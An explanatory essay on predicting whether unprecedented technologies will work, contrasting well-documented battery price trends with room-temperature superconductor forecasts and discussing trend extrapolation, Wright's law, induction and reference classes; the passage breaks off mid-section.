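# Predicting whether an untried technology will work, and why such predictions can look like faith

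## What is being predicted when a technology has no precedent

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, or whether anyone will get it to work at all. Forecasters often extend a record of past measurements. But sometimes they forecast a device or material that nobody has yet made, so there is no record of it to extend. People make confident forecasts in both situations, and two cases from the physical sciences show how much the situations differ.

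The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed the price of lithium-ion battery packs every year since 2010. Colin McKerracher, its head of clean transport, gives the average price as $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of about 16% a year. The price rose only once in that period, in 2022, and McKerracher lists falling battery prices among the things in the car business that one can count on every year. For the cells inside the packs, Our World in Data's *Price of lithium-ion battery cells* has a series that goes back to 1991. Anyone forecasting next year's price can therefore start from decades of data and add what the industry knows about why prices change. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) cited overcapacity in Chinese factories, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells, which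 outweighed higher metal prices, and forecast another fall for 2026. Bloomberg's *Why global battery prices are expected to drop again in 2026* (2025) gives the forecast as $105.

In 2026 the average price rose 5% to $117, as Kothari (2026) reported in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. The 5% is adjusted for inflation, according to TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026). Orders for grid storage, American tariffs and Chinese tax changes pushed the price up. The forecasters got the direction wrong, but they missed by only about 10%, on a product whose price had fallen by more than 90% since 2010, and they learned of the error within a year.

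One example is the question of whether anyone will find a material that superconducts at room temperature, about 300 kelvin (27 °C), and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a critical temperature, which at ordinary pressure is far below freezing for every known material. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) lists the records as 4.2 K in mercury in 1911, 23.2 K in a niobium compound in 1974, 93 K in a copper oxide in 1987, and 133 K in another copper oxide in 1993. The record at ordinary pressure then stood for more than thirty years, until the same group reported 151 K.

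Mourachkine (2004), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity*, extrapolated from these points too. He reasoned that if the record kept rising as it had for copper oxides, a room-temperature superconductor would arrive in 2010, and he had "no doubts" that the field would have one for its centenary in 2011. He also noted that the record had grown about 32-fold since 1911 and needed to grow only another 2.6-fold to reach 350 K. But those figures give no reason to expect that a further factor of 2.6 would be easier to achieve than the earlier ones. In 2011 the record at ordinary pressure was the same as in 1993. Each jump up to 1993 came from a different material, and nobody could have predicted from the earlier points which material would come next, or when.

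### Four questions inside "it will work"

Predicting whether a technology will work requires first defining it. Mourachkine notes that "room-temperature superconductor" can mean a material whose critical temperature is about 300 K, or one that does useful work at 300 K. Engineers run superconductors at a half to two-thirds of their critical temperature, so heavy-duty use at room temperature would need a critical temperature of about 450 K. Luo (2025), in *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, adds that a useful material must also tolerate strong magnetic fields and large currents, and should ideally be stable, non-toxic and cheap. The copper oxide that holds the record is toxic, sensitive to air and hard to make.

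Pressure matters as much as temperature in a forecast about superconductors. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) report superconductivity at up to 298 K in a hydrogen-rich compound squeezed to about 250 gigapascals, roughly two and a half million times atmospheric pressure. If other laboratories confirm this, any forecast of a room-temperature superconductor that didn't specify the pressure has already come true. In *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure*, Flores-Livas, Boeri and colleagues (2019) distinguished the two goals. They thought room-temperature superconductivity under pressure might be imminent, but treated lowering the pressure as an open problem.

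With the target fixed, "it will work" still runs together at least four questions:

1. Do the laws of nature allow it?
2. Can this approach reach it?
3. Will anyone finish the work?
4. By when?

An approach, or technical approach, here means a particular way of trying to build something, as distinct from the goal, which other approaches might also reach. *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between what nature allows and what an approach can reach. In a conventional superconductor, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, a mechanism physicists understand well. The critical temperature depends mainly on the average frequency of the vibrations and how strongly they act on the electrons. Gao and colleagues calculated both for more than 20,000 metals. An average frequency near the top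 of the range they found, combined with strong coupling, would give a critical temperature of about 260 K by the standard formula. But high frequencies raise the average while low frequencies strengthen the coupling, and no material in the set came close to having both. The highest calculated critical temperatures were 100 to 120 K, for unstable compounds that no one has made. Gao and colleagues conclude that reaching room temperature with this approach at ordinary pressure is "extremely unlikely", although no physical law forbids it.

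Whether anyone will finish the work depends on money, patience and other people's opinions, not on calculations about crystals. Mourachkine e-mailed his proposal to several laboratories and received no reply, which he attributed partly to the common belief that superconductivity cannot occur at room temperature. He may have been wrong about the physics, but even if he had been right, the lack of replies would have delayed the discovery. The Communications of the ACM column *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future* similarly argues that adoption depends on human decisions, whose timing nobody can compute. It also gives examples of predictions that were wrong only about the date. In the 1960s, MIT researchers predicted that computing would be a common utility by the 1980s, about thirty years too early.

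Each question presupposes a yes to the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose someone puts the chance that a technology is physically possible at 90%, the chance that a particular approach can then achieve it at 30%, the chance that somebody then finishes the work at 50%, and the chance that this happens within twenty years at 40%. The product of these invented numbers is 5.4%. This person can truthfully answer "90%" when asked whether the technology is possible and "about 5%" when asked whether the approach will deliver it within twenty years. Two people who agreed on all four numbers could still argue if one kept quoting the 90% and the other the 5%. The chance that any approach will reach the goal within twenty years is a separate figure, at least as high as the chance for any single approach.

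Predictions of the highest possible critical temperature show a similar pattern. Three theoretical papers from 2024, which Gao and colleagues discuss, put the ceiling for conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure somewhere between 300 and 600 K. This conflicts with "extremely unlikely" only in part. Gao and colleagues do dispute one of the estimates, which they think rests on an unrealistically high vibration frequency. Otherwise, the two sides address different questions. The 2024 limits are derived from fundamental constants, while Gao and colleagues ask what critical temperatures occur among compounds that a chemist might conceivably make. An older prediction has also had mixed results. In the 1960s and 1970s many physicists expected conventional superconductors to stop at 30 to 40 K. At ordinary pressure they were still right in 2025, when the conventional record was 39 K. Anyone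 who dropped the qualifications and said that no superconductor would pass 40 K was wrong by 1987.

People can still disagree after this sorting. Gao and colleagues called it unproven and highly speculative to make a high-temperature superconductor under pressure and then quickly return it to ordinary pressure. A year later Deng and colleagues did this with a copper oxide. They squeezed crystals to between 10 and 30 gigapascals, cooled them to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. The crystals kept a critical temperature of up to 151 K, compared with 133 K for the untreated material. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure*, senior author Ching-Wu Chu draws the hopeful conclusion that, since others have reached room-temperature superconductivity under pressure, his group's method can preserve such a state after the pressure is released. There is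 evidence for each step, but none yet that the two can be combined. The material that reached 298 K is a hydride, not a copper oxide. A room-temperature superconductor would also have to remain stable at room temperature, and the critical temperature of one of his group's samples fell from 147 K to 143 K after it had warmed that far.

### Degrees of novelty

A technology is unprecedented if its success depends on a principle or a combination that nobody has ever made to work. This is a matter of degree. An improved part in a familiar machine has the most precedent. A battery maker who switches from nickel-based cells to lithium iron phosphate changes the chemistry of one component and can look up what both kinds cost. According to BloombergNEF, packs averaged $128 and $81 per kilowatt-hour respectively in 2025. A new design has less precedent because it puts known principles into an arrangement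 with little or no record. One example is the solid-state electrolyte, which replaces the liquid in a lithium cell with a solid. BloombergNEF lists it among the emerging technologies that it expects to lower prices later.

A technology has the least precedent when it relies on a new principle. When superconductivity was discovered in copper oxides in 1986, Mourachkine writes, most people in the field first thought there must be a new mechanism, because oxides conduct badly and the known mechanism could not work at such high temperatures.

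The same goal can fall at different points on this scale, depending on the approach. Trapping a hydride's high-pressure state at ordinary pressure would be a new combination of things people have done separately. Finding a material that superconducts at 300 K by a mechanism no one has described would take a new principle, and a forecaster would have much less evidence for expecting that.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

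In the study of forecasting, a *credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks battery prices have a 90% chance of falling next year has a credence of 0.9 in a fall. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events they give a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so the rise in battery prices in 2026 does not by itself show that someone who gave a fall a probability of 0.9 was badly calibrated.

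A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand, such as all earlier claims of superconductivity at room temperature. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that class. Pack prices fell in fourteen of the fifteen years to 2025, a base rate of 93%. For claims of room-temperature superconductivity, the base rate of success was close to zero when Mourachkine wrote. He knew of more than twenty papers that reported superconductivity near or above room temperature, but most researchers rejected them because no one else could reproduce the results. Deng and colleagues saw a hint of superconductivity at 172 K in one sample and report that they failed to get it again. A forecaster who picks a different class may get a different base rate.

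The *outside view* is a forecast based on similar past cases. A physicist takes it when she doubts a new claim because earlier claims like it failed. The *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the case itself, and she takes it when she examines the resistance curves behind the new claim. The two views can agree and both be wrong. For batteries in 2026, the outside view favoured a fall in price by fourteen to one, and the inside view also favoured a fall because there were surplus factories and cheaper cells.

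### Four grounds for a forecast, and the word "faith"

A forecaster can defend a probability estimate by citing a trend, past cases, a theory, or the judgement of people with a record of being right.

The battery analyst has evidence of each kind. The trend is the price series. For past cases, Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that prices in young industries generally drop steeply and later flatten out. The theory is modest but workable, an account of what a battery costs to make and why. BloombergNEF also publishes forecasts that anyone can check a year later, as happened in 2026, so its judgement can be scored over time.

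There is less evidence for predicting the superconductor, though the amount varies by approach. The trend consists of a handful of jumps, and extending it has already failed once. Past cases give little help, since the big advance of the 1980s surprised nearly everyone. Theory is strong enough for conventional superconductors that Gao and colleagues can argue in detail that this approach will fall short. It is much weaker for other materials, and Deng and colleagues can only conjecture why their copper oxide kept its higher critical temperature. No one has a record of correct forecasts about room-temperature superconductors at ordinary pressure, because there has never been one. A first success is also not a recurrence, and the column in Communications of the ACM observes that models forecast well when they use something that recurs, such as the motion of the planets, and that forecasters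 go wrong when they assume a recurrence that never comes.

When all four grounds are weak, people start to talk about faith. Philosophers use the word in several senses, and the belief need not be religious or foolish. Two circumstances seem to be enough. First, informed people reach opposite and confident views from the same evidence. Mourachkine had no doubts about 2011, though it was commonly believed that a room-temperature superconductor was impossible. Second, no early test can settle the matter. A battery forecast can be checked after a year, but however many materials fail, someone who believes in a room-temperature superconductor of an unknown kind can correctly say that others remain untried, while a sceptic can say that the failures are what one would expect if there were nothing to find. Only a success would end the argument, and until then each has some excuse for thinking that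 the other's confidence comes from something other than the evidence.

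## Forecasts that rest on a measured trend

A trend is the easiest of the four grounds to test. In a test called hindcasting, a forecaster hides the later part of a price record, predicts it from the earlier part, and measures the error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre, Japanese beer and American milk. They were testing trend extrapolation, which means forecasting a quantity by extending its measured past course. They wanted to know how large its errors usually are and whether a forecaster could estimate their likely size in advance.

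They started from Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised law is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, with a different percentage for each technology. No real price falls that smoothly, so Farmer and Lafond added noise:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y, so a drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. The noise, n(t), is a new random shock each year, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

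The older way to fit Moore's law was to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the costs and treat each year's departure from the line as temporary. A random walk model instead treats each shock as permanent, so if a shortage of a raw material raises the price by 20% this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Errors therefore accumulate as the forecast extends further ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than the straight line, especially over short periods.

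To forecast with this model, the forecaster averages recent yearly changes in log cost and adds that average to the latest log cost once for each year ahead. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly points, so for the main test Farmer and Lafond averaged just the five most recent changes. They then made every forecast the data allowed, up to twenty years ahead, for a total of 6,391.

### How large the errors are

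Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The estimated drift may differ from the true drift, and that mistake repeats every year. New shocks also arrive that nobody could have known about. Let m be the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster averages and τ (tau) the number of years ahead. In units of the squared volatility, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from the new shocks. Their variances add up, one for each year, and even an endless record of past prices would not remove them. The second term, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². A longer record shrinks this term. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the volatility. It is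 close to 1 for a long record and equals 2 when m is 5.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Ten years of that drift would lower the log cost by 1.0, which reduces the price from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.30. With τ = 10 years and m = 33 past changes, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. Multiplying by 32/30, taking the square root and multiplying by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.56 in the log cost. This is a factor of about 1.75 in either direction, so the range is $0.17 to $0.53 per watt.

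With only five past changes, and the same drift and volatility, the sum becomes 10 + 100/5, or 30, and the fraction in front doubles it to 60. The typical error is a factor of 3.2, and the range runs from $0.09 to $0.96. The central forecast is still $0.30, but the top of the range is above the 2013 price, so the forecaster can no longer be confident that modules will get cheaper.

The average squared error in the hindcasts was about twice what this formula predicts, too large a gap for chance to explain. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, since a good year for costs tends to follow another good year. With a carry-over of 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the observed ones. In a ten-year forecast for solar modules, this change raises the typical error from a factor of 1.75 to about 2.1.

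Farmer and Lafond then divided each error by the size the corrected formula predicted for that technology and number of years. After this rescaling, the errors from all 53 technologies fitted a single distribution, the bell-shaped curve called Student's t. Someone with only the price record of solar modules can therefore use the records of plastics and disk drives to judge how far such extrapolations tend to miss. On this basis, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

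One weakness is that Farmer and Lafond chose the figure of 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated the carry-over from the individual series instead, the average was about 0.25, and with that value the errors did not fit the distribution. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, they tuned only one number, and it had to suit twenty forecasting horizons at once. The error bars are best read as a good summary of how trend forecasts have performed, even if the model is wrong about why.

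A trend can also change, which economists call a structural break. For example, the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for a long time, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but they left them in the data, so the measured errors include those that breaks caused. Breaks made the forecasts moderately worse. Forecasts improved as the averaging period grew from 4 changes to 16, which we would not expect if drifts changed often. More than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few of the series are long enough to test this.

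Fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict. Milk had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83.

### Technologies that have no series

The expected squared error is finite only when m is greater than 3. With four past changes, the fraction in front of the formula is 3. With only one, the forecaster cannot estimate the volatility, and with none there is no drift to extend. A technology that nobody has made to work has no past changes, so the method cannot give it an error bar. Pooling the 53 technologies does not help, because the pooled curve describes errors around a technology's own drift, in units of its own volatility, and an untried technology has neither.

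The choice of technologies also matters. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, petrol, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity had the steepest cost rise in the set, with a drift of +0.13. Farmer and Lafond say they are interested in technologies that improve, and it is reasonable to ask how steadily those improve. But they judged improvement on each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts then treated as unknown.

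A planner in the 1960s could not have applied that filter. In the late 1950s, nuclear power came into practical use in a commercial power station and solar cells on a satellite. By 2013 solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity had become more expensive. The hindcasts test how well the solar trend could be extended by someone who already knows that solar succeeded.

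The data, most of which come from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, had also been filtered earlier. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used only series from that database with at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used much the same data and warns of a likely "strong sample bias", because the series are examples that earlier researchers had published.

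So a technology gets into these tests only after someone has made it work, sold it for years and kept records that a researcher chose to collect. A room-temperature superconductor has no price to record, and neither does any other device that failed in the laboratory. The 53 series are good evidence that a product which has been getting cheaper will keep getting cheaper at a similar rate, but they don't show how often a proposed technology becomes a product.

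### Wright's law

Moore's law relates cost to time, while the older Wright's law relates it to the total number of units made. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number made doubled. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the cost of solar modules falls by 23% per doubling. Wright's law appeals to anyone promoting a new technology because it offers both an explanation, that people learn by making things, and a way to lower costs, which is to make more of them.

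Nagy and colleagues tested six such rules by using earlier data to forecast later costs that were already known for 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was close behind. The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws give similar results. If total production grows by a steady percentage each year, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a fixed percentage fall per year, so the two laws make the same forecast. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, the log of total production grew by 0.318 a year, and the log of cost fell by 0.38 for each increase of 1 in the log of production. Multiplying these figures gives a fall in log cost of 0.121 a year, which matches the fall they measured directly.

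Lafond and colleagues tested the two laws again on 51 technologies and found Wright's only slightly better, even though they used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

Only a sudden change in production would distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. If production suddenly began growing twice as fast, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of fall as before. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between them. A government that subsidises production to lower costs is relying on production to cause the fall. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between production and cost as well established, but not the causation, since a lower price also leads people to buy more, and research can lower costs without any production.

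Some of the fitted values are hard to interpret as learning. For isopropyl alcohol, the estimate implies that cost falls by almost 70% each time total production doubles, but at the rate it was growing, total production would have taken thirty years to double, and the data cover only nine years.

A close fit to past data is weaker evidence than a successful hindcast. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits Wright's law to the cost of launching payloads into space. Total payload accounts for 79% of the variation in the log of launch cost over the whole period and 95% since the turn of the century. The fit is very good, but it was made to costs that were already known, so it doesn't test the law's forecasts. One of the six rules that Nagy and colleagues tried, a combination of Wright's law and Moore's law, also fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison.

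People also apply Wright's law to technologies that do not exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the average cost of a unit as Y = aXᵇ, where X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first one and b sets the speed of learning. The standard applies the formula to parts that "may plausibly experience manufacturing learning", such as repeated magnet modules. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so a has to come from an engineering estimate and b from experience with other products. The formula is a sensible way to estimate what the fiftieth plant might cost if the first one works, but it starts at X = 1, so it does not include the chance that the first one will work.

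### What licenses an extrapolation

Even with a long data series, a forecaster has to choose which curve to extend. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation. They noted that no method is generally accepted as the best and that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

The main alternative to steady exponential growth is the S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts how the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to two, and notes that S-curves are compatible with this history. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, the long exponential trends in computing are several S-curves added together, each from a different innovation. If that is right, the trend continues only if a new innovation is ready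 when the old one levels off, and a forecaster who extends the smooth line is relying on inventions that may not exist yet.

The philosopher of science John Norton has a general account of why no formula can make this choice. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is safe enough for a chemistry textbook. The difference lies in the substances. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

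Norton concludes that facts about a particular domain, not a universal rule, justify inferring from observed cases to new ones. His slogan is "All induction is local." Requiring the samples to be uniform would not save a universal rule, because the respect in which they must be uniform depends on the domain. For bismuth it is a matter of chemistry, which would not help with wax or prices.

On this view, a few cases can be enough if the right facts are known. *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (Norton, 2020) gives the example of Marie Curie, who needed several tons of ore residue and several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride. She and Ernest Rutherford still described the crystals of radium chloride in general, without hedging. They could do this because chemists already knew that a given salt has a characteristic crystal system.

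The same knowledge determines what one can safely generalise. Table salt usually forms cubes, but it can form octahedra when urea is present, so not all salt crystals are cubes. It is safe to say that all salt crystals belong to the cubic system, which includes both shapes.

Extrapolating a price trend also needs this kind of justification. One justification could be that the causes of past price falls are still present, for instance that factories are still growing and engineers still have known inefficiencies to remove. Farmer and Lafond deliberately leave out such details. They rely on the finding that many improving products have followed the same kind of random walk, which justifies extrapolation only for products of that kind.

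The record temperatures for superconductivity are closer to the wax example, because the materials that set them do not all work by the same mechanism. Mourachkine had real measurements to extend, but he lacked this kind of justification for extending them. The philosopher Karl Popper made a related point when he distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them.

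*The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines learning curves for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. It concludes that a forecaster has to understand what drives costs down before choosing a model. It matters, for example, whether the makers of one design learn from the production of another. The paper gives nuclear reactors, whose costs have risen with experience, as an example of experience curves failing.

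*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) raises a similar question about the costs of a solar installation other than the modules. If installers learn only from projects in their own country, these costs will drift apart between countries that build at different speeds. That reason for divergence disappears if they learn from projects everywhere. Two forecasters with the same price records could therefore make different forecasts because they disagree about whether installers learn from projects in other countries.

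*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) criticizes Norton's theory on the grounds that the central disputes between theories of induction are about standards and aims, not facts. The objection has some merit. Two forecasters might agree on every fact about solar modules and still choose different methods, because one wants the smallest average error and the other wants above all to avoid a huge one. But that would be a disagreement about what makes a forecast good, and it would not make the inference about wax any safer.

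Another difficulty is more serious for an untried technology. Norton holds that the facts justify an inference whether or not the scientist knows them. Some undiscovered fact about materials may justify confidence in a room-temperature superconductor, but until somebody discovers it, a confident forecaster cannot use it to persuade a doubter.

### From the quantity measured to the outcome of interest

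A measured trend can be used to forecast only the quantity that was measured. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, which they distinguish from the cost of solar electricity. That cost also depends on installation, sunshine and interest rates, and increasingly on storage as solar power supplies more of the grid. Costs beyond the module had not been falling as fast, and Farmer and Lafond had no consistent records of them.

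One forecast compares solar modules with an imaginary competitor that starts at a third of the price and on average gets no cheaper. If solar prices fall by an average of 10% a year, solar draws level after about eleven years, when it has a 50% chance of being the cheaper of the two. The conclusion that customers would then switch also assumes that the two products do the same job. For electricity that is not quite true, since solar panels produce nothing at night.

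Error bars for forecasts of one quantity do not apply to forecasts of another. Farmer and Lafond tested thousands of cost forecasts, but they could not use those tests to judge how far to trust a forecast of production, even for the same technology. When they extended the growth of solar power, they found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond attached no probability to their figure, and they warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth.

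The gap between a measured trend and a predicted outcome is widest when the outcome is of a new kind. Suppose the cost of launching a kilogram into space keeps falling as Wright's law predicts. A company that already operates satellites can work out the launch price at which a larger fleet would pay for itself, because it knows what satellites earn. But someone who infers from the same trend that people will live permanently on Mars must also assume that transport cost is the obstacle. That assumption may be wrong, because settlers would also have to grow food, withstand radiation and raise healthy children in low gravity, and launch prices are not evidence of whether they could. Predicting a new kind of ability from AI scaling laws, or from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems complete, requires a similar assumption.

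More data on a trend does little to support the further premise that a project would succeed if the trend continued. Suppose a forecaster is 95% confident that launch costs will fall to some level by 2050, and 40% confident that a settlement would succeed if they did. The chance of a settlement by this route is 38%. Another ten years of data on launch prices might raise the first figure to 99%, but the chance of a settlement would still be only about 40%.

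## Choosing past cases to compare with

A forecaster can estimate how likely a Mars settlement would be to succeed once transport was cheap by finding similar past cases and counting how often they succeeded. She cannot get that estimate from launch prices. Comparing with past cases is easy when the question is familiar. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in which a forecaster has to guess whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. About 62% of American households do, so the forecaster starts from 62% and only then considers what she knows about the Renzettis.

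Some evidence suggests that this habit helps. Tetlock's research team gave volunteers about an hour of training, which included the use of comparison classes, for a forecasting tournament held by the American intelligence services' research agency. Tetlock (2015) reports in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the training improved their probability judgements by about 10% over the following year. But their questions mostly concerned politics and economics and had deadlines, so the result is weaker evidence about inventions that nobody has made to work.

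### One event, many classes

The Renzettis are an American household, but they may also have young children or live in a small flat, and pets are more common in some of these groups than in others. This is the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different base rate in each, and nothing in the data shows which class to use. Adding details does not solve the problem, because each detail makes the class more like the case at hand but leaves fewer members to count. A complete description fits only the case itself, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

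Philosophers have usually treated this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that define a probability as a degree of belief. A person can have a credence of 0.3 without mentioning any class, but to explain why it is 0.3 and not 0.03, she will probably have to compare the event with other events of some kind.

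Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. A project's chance of success given public funding and its chance given a prototype are then separate quantities, so they can differ without contradiction. He concedes that a person still has to decide which one to act on. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who treats a patient's probability of recovery as a degree of belief must still decide which objective facts should constrain it.

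Tetlock advises forecasters to look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique. One of his examples is the 2015 standoff between Greece's government and its creditors, which many people thought would end with Greece leaving the euro. One comparison class is the euro's nineteen members, none of which had ever left, and this suggests a probability near zero. Another is other monetary unions, some of which had broken up. The one between the Czech Republic and Slovakia lasted only weeks in 1993, which suggests a higher probability. A third class is disputes between governments and their lenders, many of which end in a late compromise.

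Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) later listed a Greek exit among the events that have no reference class but about which people can still report a belief. The two treatments differ less than they seem to, because a forecaster with several reference classes and no reason to prefer one is not much better off than a forecaster with none.

Dawn's *Forecasts about Greek eurozone exit* noted that economists were quoting quite precise probabilities of a Greek exit, even though statisticians would call the odds impossible to calculate. The Market Monetarist's blog post *Hypermind prediction* reported that at one point the chance of an exit in 2015 on the prediction market Hypermind was nearly 50%. Greece kept the euro, but that doesn't show that 50% was a bad estimate, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time.

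More data helps only when there are many predictions to make. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone predicting many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A bank with thousands of borrowers can group them in different ways and see which grouping predicts defaults best. Tetlock drew the same contrast in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)*, Conversations with Tyler, 2020). He said that base rates are "elusive" for events such as a settlement on Mars, and that predicting them is unlike screening applicants for a credit card.

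### Three classes for one superconductor

Ching-Wu Chu's plan to keep a room-temperature superconductor working after releasing the pressure is a suitable test case because nobody has carried it out. It belongs to at least three classes from which we could choose past cases to compare it with.

The widest comparison group is all ambitious research programmes. Tetlock told Cowen that most projects most scientists start probably don't succeed, which would put the base rate below one half, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Measuring the rate would require a list of programmes drawn up when they began and a definition of success that nobody changed afterwards. Lists compiled later tend to omit programmes that ended quietly, which makes success look too common. Counting programmes that are still running as failures understates how many will eventually succeed, but leaving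 them out removes many of the slow and difficult ones.

A narrower class is programmes with a working small-scale demonstration. We expect more of these to succeed because they have already passed one test, but people can disagree about what counts as a demonstration. At the Edge class, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from a laboratory demonstration to use on a mission. Labels like these help if someone assigns them before the outcome is known.

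It is unclear whether Chu's plan has reached the first stage, because researchers have reported its two steps only in different materials. An optimist could count the two results together as a demonstration, but a sceptic could reply that a demonstration requires one material that does both. The records also make technologies that reached this stage look more successful than they were, because historians trace successful products back to a first prototype and call it the demonstration, while few people look for prototypes that led nowhere.

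The third class is claims that a breakthrough is near. The base rate of success looks very low, and Mourachkine's forecast for 2011 is one of the failures. But as long as a goal is unreached, every claim that it is near has failed so far, and this was also true of every achieved goal until just before someone reached it. A fairer class would include achieved goals, but people who collect past predictions tend to favour the embarrassing ones. A forecaster must also decide how to count predictions that came true late, such as the one from MIT about computing as a utility.

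Suppose good records did exist and showed that 10% of ambitious programmes succeed, 40% of those with a demonstration succeed, and 2% of claims that a breakthrough is near come true. These numbers are invented, but their spread is realistic. Chu's plan arguably belongs to all three classes, and the success rate for programmes in all three can't be calculated from these rates alone. Averaging them would not help, because nothing justifies giving the classes equal weight. Most programmes with a demonstration are also ambitious, so a forecaster who accepts that there has been a demonstration has good reason to prefer 40% to 10%. The 2% deserves less weight if people in almost every field claim that success is near, since the claim would then hardly distinguish Chu's plan from others.

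Part of the gap between the 40% success rate for demonstrations and the 2% rate for breakthrough claims could come from which failures people record and remember. Failed prototypes that are forgotten make the first rate look too high, and memorable failures make the second look too low.

The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* observes that a forecaster can almost always pick a class that gives the result she wants. She can guard against this by choosing the class before looking up its base rate, or better still, by having a reason for the choice. On Norton's account of induction, the reason would be a fact about the domain, such as that the past projects faced the same obstacle as the new one. The obstacle for Chu's plan is that a material may change when the pressure is released. Diamond forms under high pressure and survives at ordinary pressure, but many other high-pressure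 materials revert or fall apart. The success rate of attempts to preserve such materials would probably be more informative than that of ambitious research in general, though the forecaster would still have to ask whether the superconductivity survives along with the crystal.

### A rule for a record of failure

Sometimes the most natural past cases to compare with are attempts at the same goal, all of which have failed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives a similar case from politics. A forecaster asked about a new war between North and South Korea might note that the two countries had not fought for about fifty years and infer that the chance of war is at most about 20% per decade.

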